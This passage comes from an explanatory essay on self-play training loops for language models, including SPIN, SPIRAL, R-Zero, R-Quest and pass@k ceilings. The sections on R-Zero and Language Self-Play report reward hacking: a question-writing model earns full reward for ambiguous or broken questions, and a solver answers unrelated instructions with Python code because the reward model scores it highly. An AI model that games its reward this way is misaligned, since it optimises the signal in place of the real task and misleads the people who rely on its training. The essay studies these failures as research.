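The first term is at least v, so no opponent can hold x̄ below v − 2ε. As the regrets shrink, the average strategy becomes unbeatable. The argument requires a zero-sum game, because ū cancels only if one player's gain equals the other's loss.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the versions, which may be very different from the latest one. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only to beat the one before. A version that always chooses rock is followed by one that always chooses paper, then one that always chooses scissors, then rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, but the player never improves overall. The average over many versions chooses each move a third of the time, so no opponent can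 beat it in the long run. The latest version always makes the same move and loses every game to anyone who chooses the right reply.

Larger games can contain such cycles alongside real differences in skill. An aggressive style might beat a greedy one but lose to a cautious one, which loses to the greedy one. Training against a mixture of old and new versions reduces the risk of cycling through the same strategies, because a new strategy has to do well against all of them. AlphaZero played only its latest network, so the theorem doesn't fully explain its success. The ring attack on KataGo shows that a program can train on millions of even games and remain far from unbeatable.

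### Outside zero-sum games

When both players can gain together, doing well against a copy may mean very little. For example, if two drivers score a point for keeping to the same side of the road, self-play could settle on the left and earn a perfect score. The same driver would fail completely in a country where everyone keeps to the right.

Brown ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate alliances. He began by looking for an unbeatable strategy, as he had in poker, and found that it didn't work well, because a good Diplomacy player has to adapt to the others at the table. He compares it to joining a table where everyone is speaking French, where it makes little sense to carry on in English. (Even in two-player poker, he notes, the minimax strategy wins less money from weak players than a strategy aimed at their mistakes.)

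Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models on Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game whose scoring can make it cooperative, competitive or anything in between. Over several rounds, the models played copies of themselves and then learned to imitate a filtered selection of those games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein report that rewards in self-play became 14 to 17 times higher. The trained models also scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than the base models when they played with or against people, so they had learned more than a code that only their copies understood. These ratios are weak evidence of how far the loop could go, because a model that starts by failing at most negotiations can multiply its score many times and still be a mediocre negotiator.

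In mathematics, a model has no opponent that gets stronger as it learns. Its success rate on a fixed set of problems rises towards 95% or 99% and the training signal fades, unless the problems were too hard to give any signal. To keep the difficulty matched to the model's ability, as an equal opponent does in chess, someone or something has to keep supplying harder problems.

### Self-play with a fixed target

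Some training methods have self-play in their name but involve no contest. One of the best known is SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. It starts with prompts and a fixed set of reference answers, which people may have written. In each round the model also answers the prompts, and training makes the reference answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write the quantity that it maximises as the average of

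σ( β log[π(y|x) / π_k(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x) / π_k(y′|x)] )

Here x is a prompt, y is its reference answer, and y′ is an answer from the previous version of the model, π_k. The function σ is increasing, and β controls how far the new version, π, moves from the old one. The previous version is the "opponent", but it can never win because SPIN always treats the reference answer as better.

This gives SPIN a built-in ceiling. If each round of training finds the best possible solution, the next version satisfies

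π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−1/β) · π*^(1/β)

where π* is the distribution of reference answers. Each new version is thus a blend of the previous one and the reference answers. Li and colleagues prove that for any β of at least 1, a standard measure of the distance to π* shrinks by at least a fraction 1/β in every round.

Suppose the reference set gives a certain answer 80% of the time and the model starts at 20%. With β = 2, the model's rate rises to 50%, 67%, 74%, 77% and 79% in successive rounds and never passes 80%. Once the model matches the reference set, its answers look just like the reference answers and there is nothing left to learn. Training moves the model toward the reference set whether or not those answers are good, so a model that already writes better answers gets worse.

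Li and colleagues tested SPIN on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average score on four tests of knowledge and common-sense reasoning had risen from 63.2 to 64.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers gave 64.9, so training the model against its earlier self added nothing on these tests. SPIN did slightly better on GSM8K, scoring 86.3% compared with 85.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

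They also ran their own variant, SPIF, for six rounds. It has the same target but limits how strongly training can push each answer up or down. The average on the four tests rose by about 2.4 points in the first round, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third, then stayed roughly flat. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is imitation and so has an upper limit. They are probably right, although the plateau alone can't prove it. SPIF used the same prompts in every round, and loops that train on a fixed set of problems also flatten when they have no reference solutions to imitate.

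### Language models that play real games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, gave language models an opponent that could win by having each model play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning. After the game, reinforcement learning rewarded the winner's text and penalised the loser's. Training lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step.

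Training one model to win from both sides turned out to be unstable. Going first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so part of each result reflects the seat and not the quality of play. The researchers therefore kept a running average b for each seat in each game, and learned from the difference

A = R − b

where R is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2, a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and produced little more than a bare move, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

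With the correction, practice at games also improved scores on other kinds of tests. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
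| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu, Yu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning that also help in mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These counts show that the habits and the scores rose together, but not that one caused the other.

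To test whether an equal opponent mattered, the researchers also trained models against fixed ones. Performance collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the model improved for a while and then levelled off, and it gained less than it did from self-play. The table compares the win rates in two of these runs.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Trained by self-play: wins against its version from 16 steps earlier |
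|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The 0% win rate at step 16 fits the argument about variance, because a model that loses every game has no wins to learn from. But variance can't explain why training levelled off later. At a win rate of 62.5% the variance is 0.234, which is nearly the maximum, so Gemini was still about the right strength. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses peculiar to Gemini. If so, an equal opponent helped both by keeping the games close and by changing often enough that no single trick worked for long.

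Self-play win rates are a weak measure of progress, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against an earlier version. By the Elo formula, a 52.3% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 16 points over 16 steps, and a 50.9% win rate to about 6 points. If these small differences are more than noise, improvement in the games was already slowing.

That would not be surprising, because tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are tiny games with known perfect strategies, and an opponent can't keep getting stronger at tic-tac-toe for long. The researchers chose 400 steps because training had converged by then. Even so, training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did.

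Some of the improvement probably had little to do with strategy. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. The base model also did worse than random play at Kuhn poker. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across those games and three new ones, but an instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without that training. In the experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, the same base model improved a great deal by studying the moves of a simple rule-based player, which suggests that many kinds of practice would help it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length, gained only 1.4 points from self-play.

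*SPIRAL* is therefore decent evidence that an equal opponent is better than a fixed one, at least over a few hundred steps. It is much weaker evidence that gains compound, since most of the benefit went to models that still had basic skills to learn, and the games were too simple to keep requiring more skill.

### Turning questions into a contest

A more direct approach is to turn the language task itself into a game, with one copy of the model asking questions and another answering them. Brown thinks people's intuitions about self-play are overfitted to games like Go and chess, according to *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a lecture he gave in October 2025. He acknowledges that self-play looks like the natural third step, because language models seem to be following AlphaGo's path from training on human data to spending more computation on each answer.

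He objects in the Latent Space interview that the minimax strategy is no longer what you want once you leave two-player zero-sum games. If one model earns points by posing questions that another can't answer, it could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers. This is very hard for a language model, but practising it isn't the kind of progress anyone wants. He doesn't rule out self-play in mathematics, but he says it won't be as easy as it was in Go because someone must first decide what the models should try to achieve.

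In chess, any move that beats you is worth learning to answer, because the aim is to avoid losing. In language reasoning, a question that a model can't answer may be important, or it may be tedious, ambiguous or impossible, and you can't tell which from its difficulty.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried such a contest with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One copy, the challenger, wrote instructions, and the other, the solver, wrote several responses to each. A separate reward model scored the responses. If V(q) is the average score for instruction q, and V is the average over all the instructions in the batch, the two roles learned from

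solver: R(q, a) − V(q)

challenger: V − V(q)

The solver gained by writing a response that scored above average for its instruction, and the challenger gained by writing instructions on which the solver did badly.

In some runs the contest eventually degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver began answering most instructions with Python code, regardless of topic, because the reward model scored this highly. To fix this, the researchers had a frozen copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both players' rewards. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But because both players can raise this reward together, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the guarantee of an unbeatable strategy no longer applies.

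The gains were modest. Kuba and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with GPT-4o as the judge. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons, while the original wins about a third against itself and ties another third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of training instructions, did about as well, at 40.9%. Continuing with self-play from the Alpaca-trained model raised its win rate to 43.1%, mostly through a large improvement on open-ended conversation, but made it worse on some other types of request. A later version of the paper also reports improvements in mathematics and coding. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model's judgments limits how much the method can improve a model.

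The challenger's instructions got harder over time. After 500 updates, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's response described this as close to impossible and included a code fragment as a proof of concept.

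## Can a language model write its own hard problems?

A chess player needs only an opponent, because the game supplies the problems. Every legal move leads to a legal position, so an opponent can't pose a problem that makes no sense. New positions keep appearing as both sides change their play. In mathematics someone has to write the questions, and in a closed loop the model has to do it.

Each question must then be valid, new and slightly too hard for the solver. Training on a question that contradicts itself teaches the solver faulty reasoning, and repeating the last round's exercises teaches it very little. The loop also needs a correct answer to each question, which the solver often can't provide because the questions are slightly beyond its ability.

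### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a closed loop that many later experiments copy or modify. They start with two copies of one base model. One copy, the proposer (they call it the Challenger), writes mathematics questions, and the other solves them. The proposer sees no example questions, only an instruction to write an original competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Each round has three stages:

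1. The proposer writes questions and the solver answers each one ten times. Five training steps then reward the proposer for questions that divide the solver's answers.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A filter keeps a question if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions that remain. Its reward is 1 when it gives the pseudo-label, which is the most common answer from the second stage, and 0 otherwise.

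Let p̂ be the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The formula gives its maximum of 1 when exactly half the answers agree, 0.6 when seven of the ten agree, and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues justify it with a version of the variance argument for even games, but that argument concerns how often the solver is right, while p̂ measures how often its answers agree.

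R-Zero lowers this reward for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score for overlap in words and short phrases, and subtracts from each question's reward the share of the batch that falls in its group.

The researchers ran the loop for four rounds on three sizes of Qwen3 base model. These are the average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Model | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
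|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Every model made nearly all its progress in the first round, and the largest kept its gains longest. Training the proposer helped, as the 4B solver gained about 7 points with the full method but 2.4 when it practised on questions from an untrained proposer. Using separate copies for the proposer and solver also helped. A single model that played both roles peaked in round one and had dropped to 43.9 by round four.

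The pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as the reference and estimated that 79% of the labels were right in the first round and 63% in the third. A second check with Gemini gave lower figures, falling from 71% to 42% over four rounds. Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main reason the models got worse, because the smallest model began to decline when about 70% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving with fewer than half right. They suspect a more general loss of variety in what the model writes.

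### Why a broken question earns full marks

The question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" has no single answer, because the sides could be 5 and 5, 6 and 4, or 7 and 3. A solver might assume a square half the time and other sides the rest. The table compares this question with three valid ones.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | p̂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy | Ten right | 1.0 | 0 |
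| Valid and hard | Five right, five different mistakes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Valid, but the solver always makes the same mistake | Ten wrong, all the same | 1.0 | 0 |
| Missing a condition | Five say 25, three say 24, two say 21 | 0.5 | 1 |

The broken question gets the proposer as much reward as the hard one, and it is much easier to write. The proposer can make the solver's answers disagree by leaving out a condition, which takes no mathematical skill. The solver then trains on the label 25, so it learns to assume that rectangles are square. The loop needs a way to judge questions, because a better judge of answers wouldn't help when no answer is correct.

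Huang and colleagues expected their filter to remove some ambiguous questions. It discards questions with very low agreement, which is often a sign of ambiguity. It can't catch the rectangle question, because one assumption is natural enough that half the answers rely on it.

### Ten rounds of R-Zero

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero on the 4B model and sampled 200 of the proposer's questions from each of the first five rounds. They had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether each question was valid. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

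The filter lowered the share of valid questions in round five from 39.5% to 27.6%, which means that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. This can be true even though Huang and colleagues found that switching off the filter lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4. The filter removes questions to which the solver gives the same answer nearly every time. These are useless for training, but most are probably valid, so removing them makes the remaining set more useful for training while raising its proportion of invalid questions.

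Li and colleagues later sorted 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets by flaw. About 29% contradicted themselves, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information. The rectangle is a mild case, since over half of the invalid questions contradicted themselves or had no solution.

The valid questions were also becoming repetitive. In a sample of 200 questions that had passed the round-five filter, the three most common types of exercise made up 59.5%. BLEU did not detect this repetition because it compares wording. It split the most common type into 22 groups, and questions in smaller groups receive smaller penalties. If one type of exercise filled 40% of a batch and formed a single group, each question of that type would lose 0.4 of its reward. If those questions were split evenly into 22 groups, each would lose less than 0.02.

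Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported a related problem in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. In their run of R-Zero, the variety of word pairs in the questions dropped by almost half within 50 steps and then recovered. But the questions also grew far longer during the recovery, and longer texts contain more different word pairs whatever their topic.

In Li and colleagues' run, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 in round three. It then kept falling, and by round ten it was 34.6, 11.57 points below the base model. By then, the solver's most common answer was right on only about 2% of the valid questions, so almost everything it was learning was wrong.

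The two teams report nearly the same peak score for R-Zero but different starting scores. Huang and colleagues measure the 4B base model at 42.6, for a best gain of 6.5 points, while Li and colleagues measure the same model at 46.2, which reduces the best gain to 2.9. Differences in prompting or grading probably explain the different starting scores. If so, more than half of the gain that Huang and colleagues report may depend on how the untrained model was tested, much as formatting accounted for some of the early progress in Song and colleagues' experiments.

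### Repairing the questions

To test whether the rise in invalid questions caused the fall in scores, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained the same 507 after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

Training on the two sets gave similar results at first, but the scores later diverged. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.9. The model trained on the other set, in which 40% of the questions were broken, finished at 46.5, barely above the base model's 46.2. By round five of the real loop, 72% of the questions were broken.

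This is the best evidence that invalid questions do damage, because most of the data stayed the same. However, a much stronger model wrote the repairs and may have improved the questions in ways besides making them valid.

### R-Quest

Li and colleagues then built R-Quest, a version of R-Zero that checks the questions. Before the loop starts, they train the solver on 1,943 of R-Zero's old questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol has labelled as valid or invalid, with answers for the valid ones. The solver can reply INVALID instead of answering. It earns 1 for a right answer or a correct rejection and loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, so it can't do well by rejecting everything.

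During the loop, the solver checks each new question nine times. If more than half the replies are INVALID, the proposer gets a negative reward. Otherwise the solver writes ten solutions, and the proposer's reward depends on how evenly the solutions divide, as in R-Zero.

The question must also be new. A frozen copy of the base model compares it with eight others from the same batch, and a single match reduces the reward to zero. If a fraction f of the batch is the same type of exercise, the chance of passing is about

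(1 − f)⁸

An exercise type that makes up 10% of the batch passes 43% of the time, while one that makes up 30% passes only 6%. The check therefore allows some repetition but discourages any one type from dominating the batch. With a stricter check of 16 comparisons instead of eight, the questions were more varied but the mathematics scores were lower, perhaps because the check also blocked harder versions of familiar exercises.

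With the validity and novelty checks in place, the solver's score no longer collapsed. It stayed above R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and peaked at 51.9 in round ten. The share of valid questions rose from 88% in round one to around 95% in later rounds. When Li and colleagues removed the validity check, the score eventually collapsed. When they removed the novelty check instead, the score declined less and stayed above the base model's.

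R-Quest's scores plateaued but did not collapse. The loop was still setting records in round ten, but the later gains were small. Its total gain over the base model was 5.75 points, and at least half of that had come by the end of round one, including 0.9 from the initial training. The best score in the first five rounds was 51.64 and the best in all ten was 51.92, so five more rounds added 0.28.

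R-Quest isn't quite a closed loop either, because the solver learns what a valid question looks like from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. Examples from that labelled set make up 10% of the solver's training data in every round. Some outside help may be unavoidable at the start, since a 4B model has such difficulty noticing contradictions.

The solver did get better at judging whether questions were valid. On R-Zero questions it had not trained on, its average accuracy across valid and invalid questions rose from 65% to 73%. This improvement helped the full method reach 51.6, while a version with a frozen judge peaked at 49.9 over the same five rounds. But R-Quest keeps out invalid questions partly by rejecting many valid ones. The final solver rejected 86% of the invalid questions, and the 73% average implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

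R-Quest also chooses its answers by vote. In round ten, the most common answer was right on 55% of the valid questions, far better than R-Zero's 2%, but a valid, original question still got a wrong label nearly half the time. R-Quest's plateau therefore doesn't show whether fresh problems would be enough if the answers were reliable.

### Bringing in human questions

Other researchers give the loop some material that the model didn't write. Yu and colleagues use a small sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Their method, R-Few, gives the proposer zero to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, limited to those with a success rate between 30% and 70%.

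The scores below compare R-Few with R-Zero and two other methods. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write and solve coding tasks, and runs the code. SPICE bases its questions on documents. Each score is an average over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | What comes from outside | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Nothing | 48.2 | 53.7 |
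| Absolute Zero | Code execution | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from an earlier paper, so small differences don't mean much, but the general pattern is believable. A few thousand human questions added one or two points, and the 8B model got as much from 5% of the collection plus its own questions as General-Reasoner got from all of it. The human examples also kept the length and variety of the generated questions steady. Yu and colleagues fairly describe R-Few as delaying R-Zero's plateau, and they don't claim to have removed it.

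### Controlling variety

*Questioning the Questions* treats repetition as the lesser of two problems, while Li, He and colleagues (2026) treat it as the main one in *R-Diverse*. They point out that R-Zero compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds without a penalty. They also object to judging similarity by wording, because a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can be the same exercise as one about cars and wheels.

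R-Diverse has a separate coding model turn each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names in place of story details. It then compares each program with the others in its batch and with those from all earlier rounds. In the paper's own results, the 4B model's score rose from 50.7 after three rounds to 52.6 after five, while R-Zero's never exceeded 49.1.

That result looks weaker in the R-Quest experiments, where R-Diverse peaked at 49.8 and R-Zero at 49.1. The R-Quest team reimplemented R-Diverse from the published description, so errors in its code may partly explain this. But variety alone wouldn't remove contradictory questions, and a question with a new kind of contradiction would still add variety.

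Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, uses a map of the subject instead of a memory of past questions. The method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 human-written problems from the MATH training set into 128 clusters by meaning. It places each generated question in the nearest cluster and multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty by

1 + 5 · exp(−n / n̄)

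Here n is a running count of the questions in that cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. A question in an empty cluster gets six times the basic reward. The multiplier falls to 2.8 in a cluster of average size and to 1.2 in one three times that size.

Mishra reports that Prism scored best on six of seven mathematics tests, leading R-Zero by about four points on AMC. Prism can push the proposer into neglected parts of competition mathematics, but it can't recognise a kind of problem that MATH doesn't contain, because every question has to go in one of the map's 128 clusters.

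### Answers from documents

Basing questions on documents helps make the questions valid and their answers correct. SPICE takes the correct answer from the source text, so the answer key doesn't depend on a vote among the solver's answers. Its proposer gets the highest reward for questions that the solver answers correctly half the time.

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, apply the idea to models that use a search engine. The proposer searches for facts, writes a question that may need several searches to answer, and supplies the answer. If k of the solver's n attempts match that answer, the proposer's reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, is

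(n − k) / (n − 1) when 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

With five attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds once and 0.25 if it succeeds four times. This formula wouldn't suit R-Zero, because when only a few of the solver's answers agree, the question may just be vague. Dr. Zero checks the attempts against an answer that doesn't come from the solver. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this answer can still be wrong if the proposer misreads a page or writes an ambiguous question.

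Their three-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6% on seven sets of factual questions, against 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar model trained on human-written questions. Their model did better than Search-R1 on all three sets of simple questions and worse on all four sets that require several steps. The seven-billion-parameter version was slightly behind Search-R1, with 37.2% against 38.4%. So on these tests, training on model-written questions worked about as well as training on human-written ones. These scores are good evidence about the quality of the questions, but not about whether another round would have helped.

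### Answers from running code

Coding problems have the most exact answers. For example, a proposer can write a short program and ask what it prints for a certain input. Running the program gives the answer, and a program that crashes can't be used as a question. According to Yu and colleagues, *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails, so the reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do.

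*Tempo-Zero* (2026) suggests how much this exactness matters. Its loop uses code to compute the answers to questions about videos. A majority vote among eight attempts would have given the wrong label to 57% of the question groups for a 4B model and 48% for an 8B model. All eight of the 4B model's attempts agreed on a wrong answer in 21% of cases, so requiring unanimity would still have let those labels through.

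Surprisingly, Absolute Zero scored slightly below R-Zero in Yu and colleagues' comparison. The most likely reason is that Absolute Zero practises on code, while R-Zero practises on mathematics, and most of the gains in that comparison came from mathematics tests. Average scores also don't show whether a model has gained new abilities or become more reliable at old ones, so other researchers have tested Absolute Zero with pass@k.

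Code can also supply material for the questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a coder to the usual proposer and solver. The coder turns the proposer's ideas into programs that draw pictures, and the solver answers questions about the pictures, so the loop needs no initial images. *MM-Zero* reports better scores on a wide range of visual reasoning tests. However, a program that runs can still draw the wrong thing, and the question may not make sense even when the picture is drawn successfully.

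Running code can check answers only to questions a program can solve, but much of mathematics consists of statements to prove. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it exactly.

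## Does the starting model set the ceiling?

If a language model fails every attempt at a problem, even a perfect answer key and a good supply of problems won't help it with that one. Many researchers therefore think these loops only make a model more reliable at what it could already do, so the base model sets the ceiling.

### A solution that never turns up

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training makes 64 attempts at it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁶⁴, or about 0.0064%. Almost always, all 64 attempts fail, so every GRPO score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

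| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0064% |

An even chance of seeing the one-in-a-million solution would take about 700,000 attempts.

AlphaZero began with random weights, but it could try every legal move in a position, its search and exploration noise kept it trying rare moves, and the rules scored every finished game. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's pretraining as a double-edged sword, because it keeps the attempts sensible enough to earn some rewards but also close to what the model already does. Whereas a chess program that tries something unusual still makes a legal move, a language model that departs far from its usual output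 usually writes nonsense, and training then discourages such departures.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues tested the idea by comparing Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by RLVR, drawing up to 1,024 answers to each problem. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

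Trained models and their starting models also solved nearly the same problems. On AIME 2024, a trained 7B model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved all of those and four others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the percentages solved:

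| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Test problems, one attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 training steps, the trained model and the base model nearly tied when each had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them matched or slightly beat the base model, so their summary that base models consistently win with many attempts is too strong here. The trained model fell more clearly behind after longer training, when it was also overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, its single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems.

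The same table is evidence that the base model is not entirely to blame for the plateau. The trained model's single-attempt score was levelling off near 28%, well below the 69% of problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. Some of that 69% may be luck, but the gap between the two scores stayed above 40 points with every algorithm.

A stronger teacher did raise the ceiling. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, but a closed loop doesn't have this outside help.

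### The support argument

Self-play may not escape the limit, even though the model trains on new problems. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this with Absolute Zero, using coding models of three and seven billion parameters. They found the familiar pattern, with the self-play models ahead at small k and the base models ahead at large k, although the difference at large k was not statistically significant. The proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, but the range of problems the solver could solve didn't measurably grow.

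Chae and colleagues conclude that the base model still bounds self-play, relying less on those curves than on a theoretical argument about a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If training penalises the new model for moving away from the base model, it can at best multiply the odds of a correct answer by some factor, as in the earlier formula for majority voting. A factor of 1,000 raises a success rate of 1% to 91%, but it raises one in a million to only one in a thousand, and a rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor.

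In practice the rate is never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so every finite answer has some probability too. They treat the limit as a practical limit on which solutions the model finds within a given number of attempts.

The strict version of the argument would apply equally to AlphaZero. If a player moves at random and has 35 choices each time, its chance of finding 40 particular moves in a row is about one in 10⁶². That is still above zero, so every brilliant game was already within the random network's support, yet nobody would say that AlphaZero learned nothing new. It didn't have to find such a game by chance at the start. A random player can beat another random player, and learning from those wins makes somewhat better wins likely. Whether a language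 model can reach a one-in-a-million solution likewise depends on easier successes that lead towards it.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

At large k, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Guessing also favours the base model in these comparisons, because its more varied answers cover more of the possibilities.

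Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions. They took the grade-school problems in GSM8K that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts, and looked for at least one attempt with sound reasoning. The base model had one for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they saw the same crossing curves in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Luck probably inflates the mathematics scores without explaining the whole pattern.

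Failure at large k also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. And if the base model already solves nearly every problem, there is little room for the trained model to solve new ones. For example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems within 256 attempts.

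Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability. On a difficult graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues report that the base model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and the trained model on 96%. With 2,048 attempts both reached 100%, so their pass@k scores are equal at that setting, even though the difference in reliability would matter to anyone using the models for this task.

### Entropy collapse

The trained models' answers vary less because of entropy collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs during training. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

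H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.056, and the model will almost always write the same thing.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues measured this in eleven public models, as described in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Over the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also gives the formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to performance R:

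R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the experiment. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.5 has a score of 0.18. The score rises to 0.43 when the model has lost 73% of its entropy, and reaches its maximum of 0.50 when the entropy is zero. On this account, the model improves by losing variety and plateaus when it has none left.
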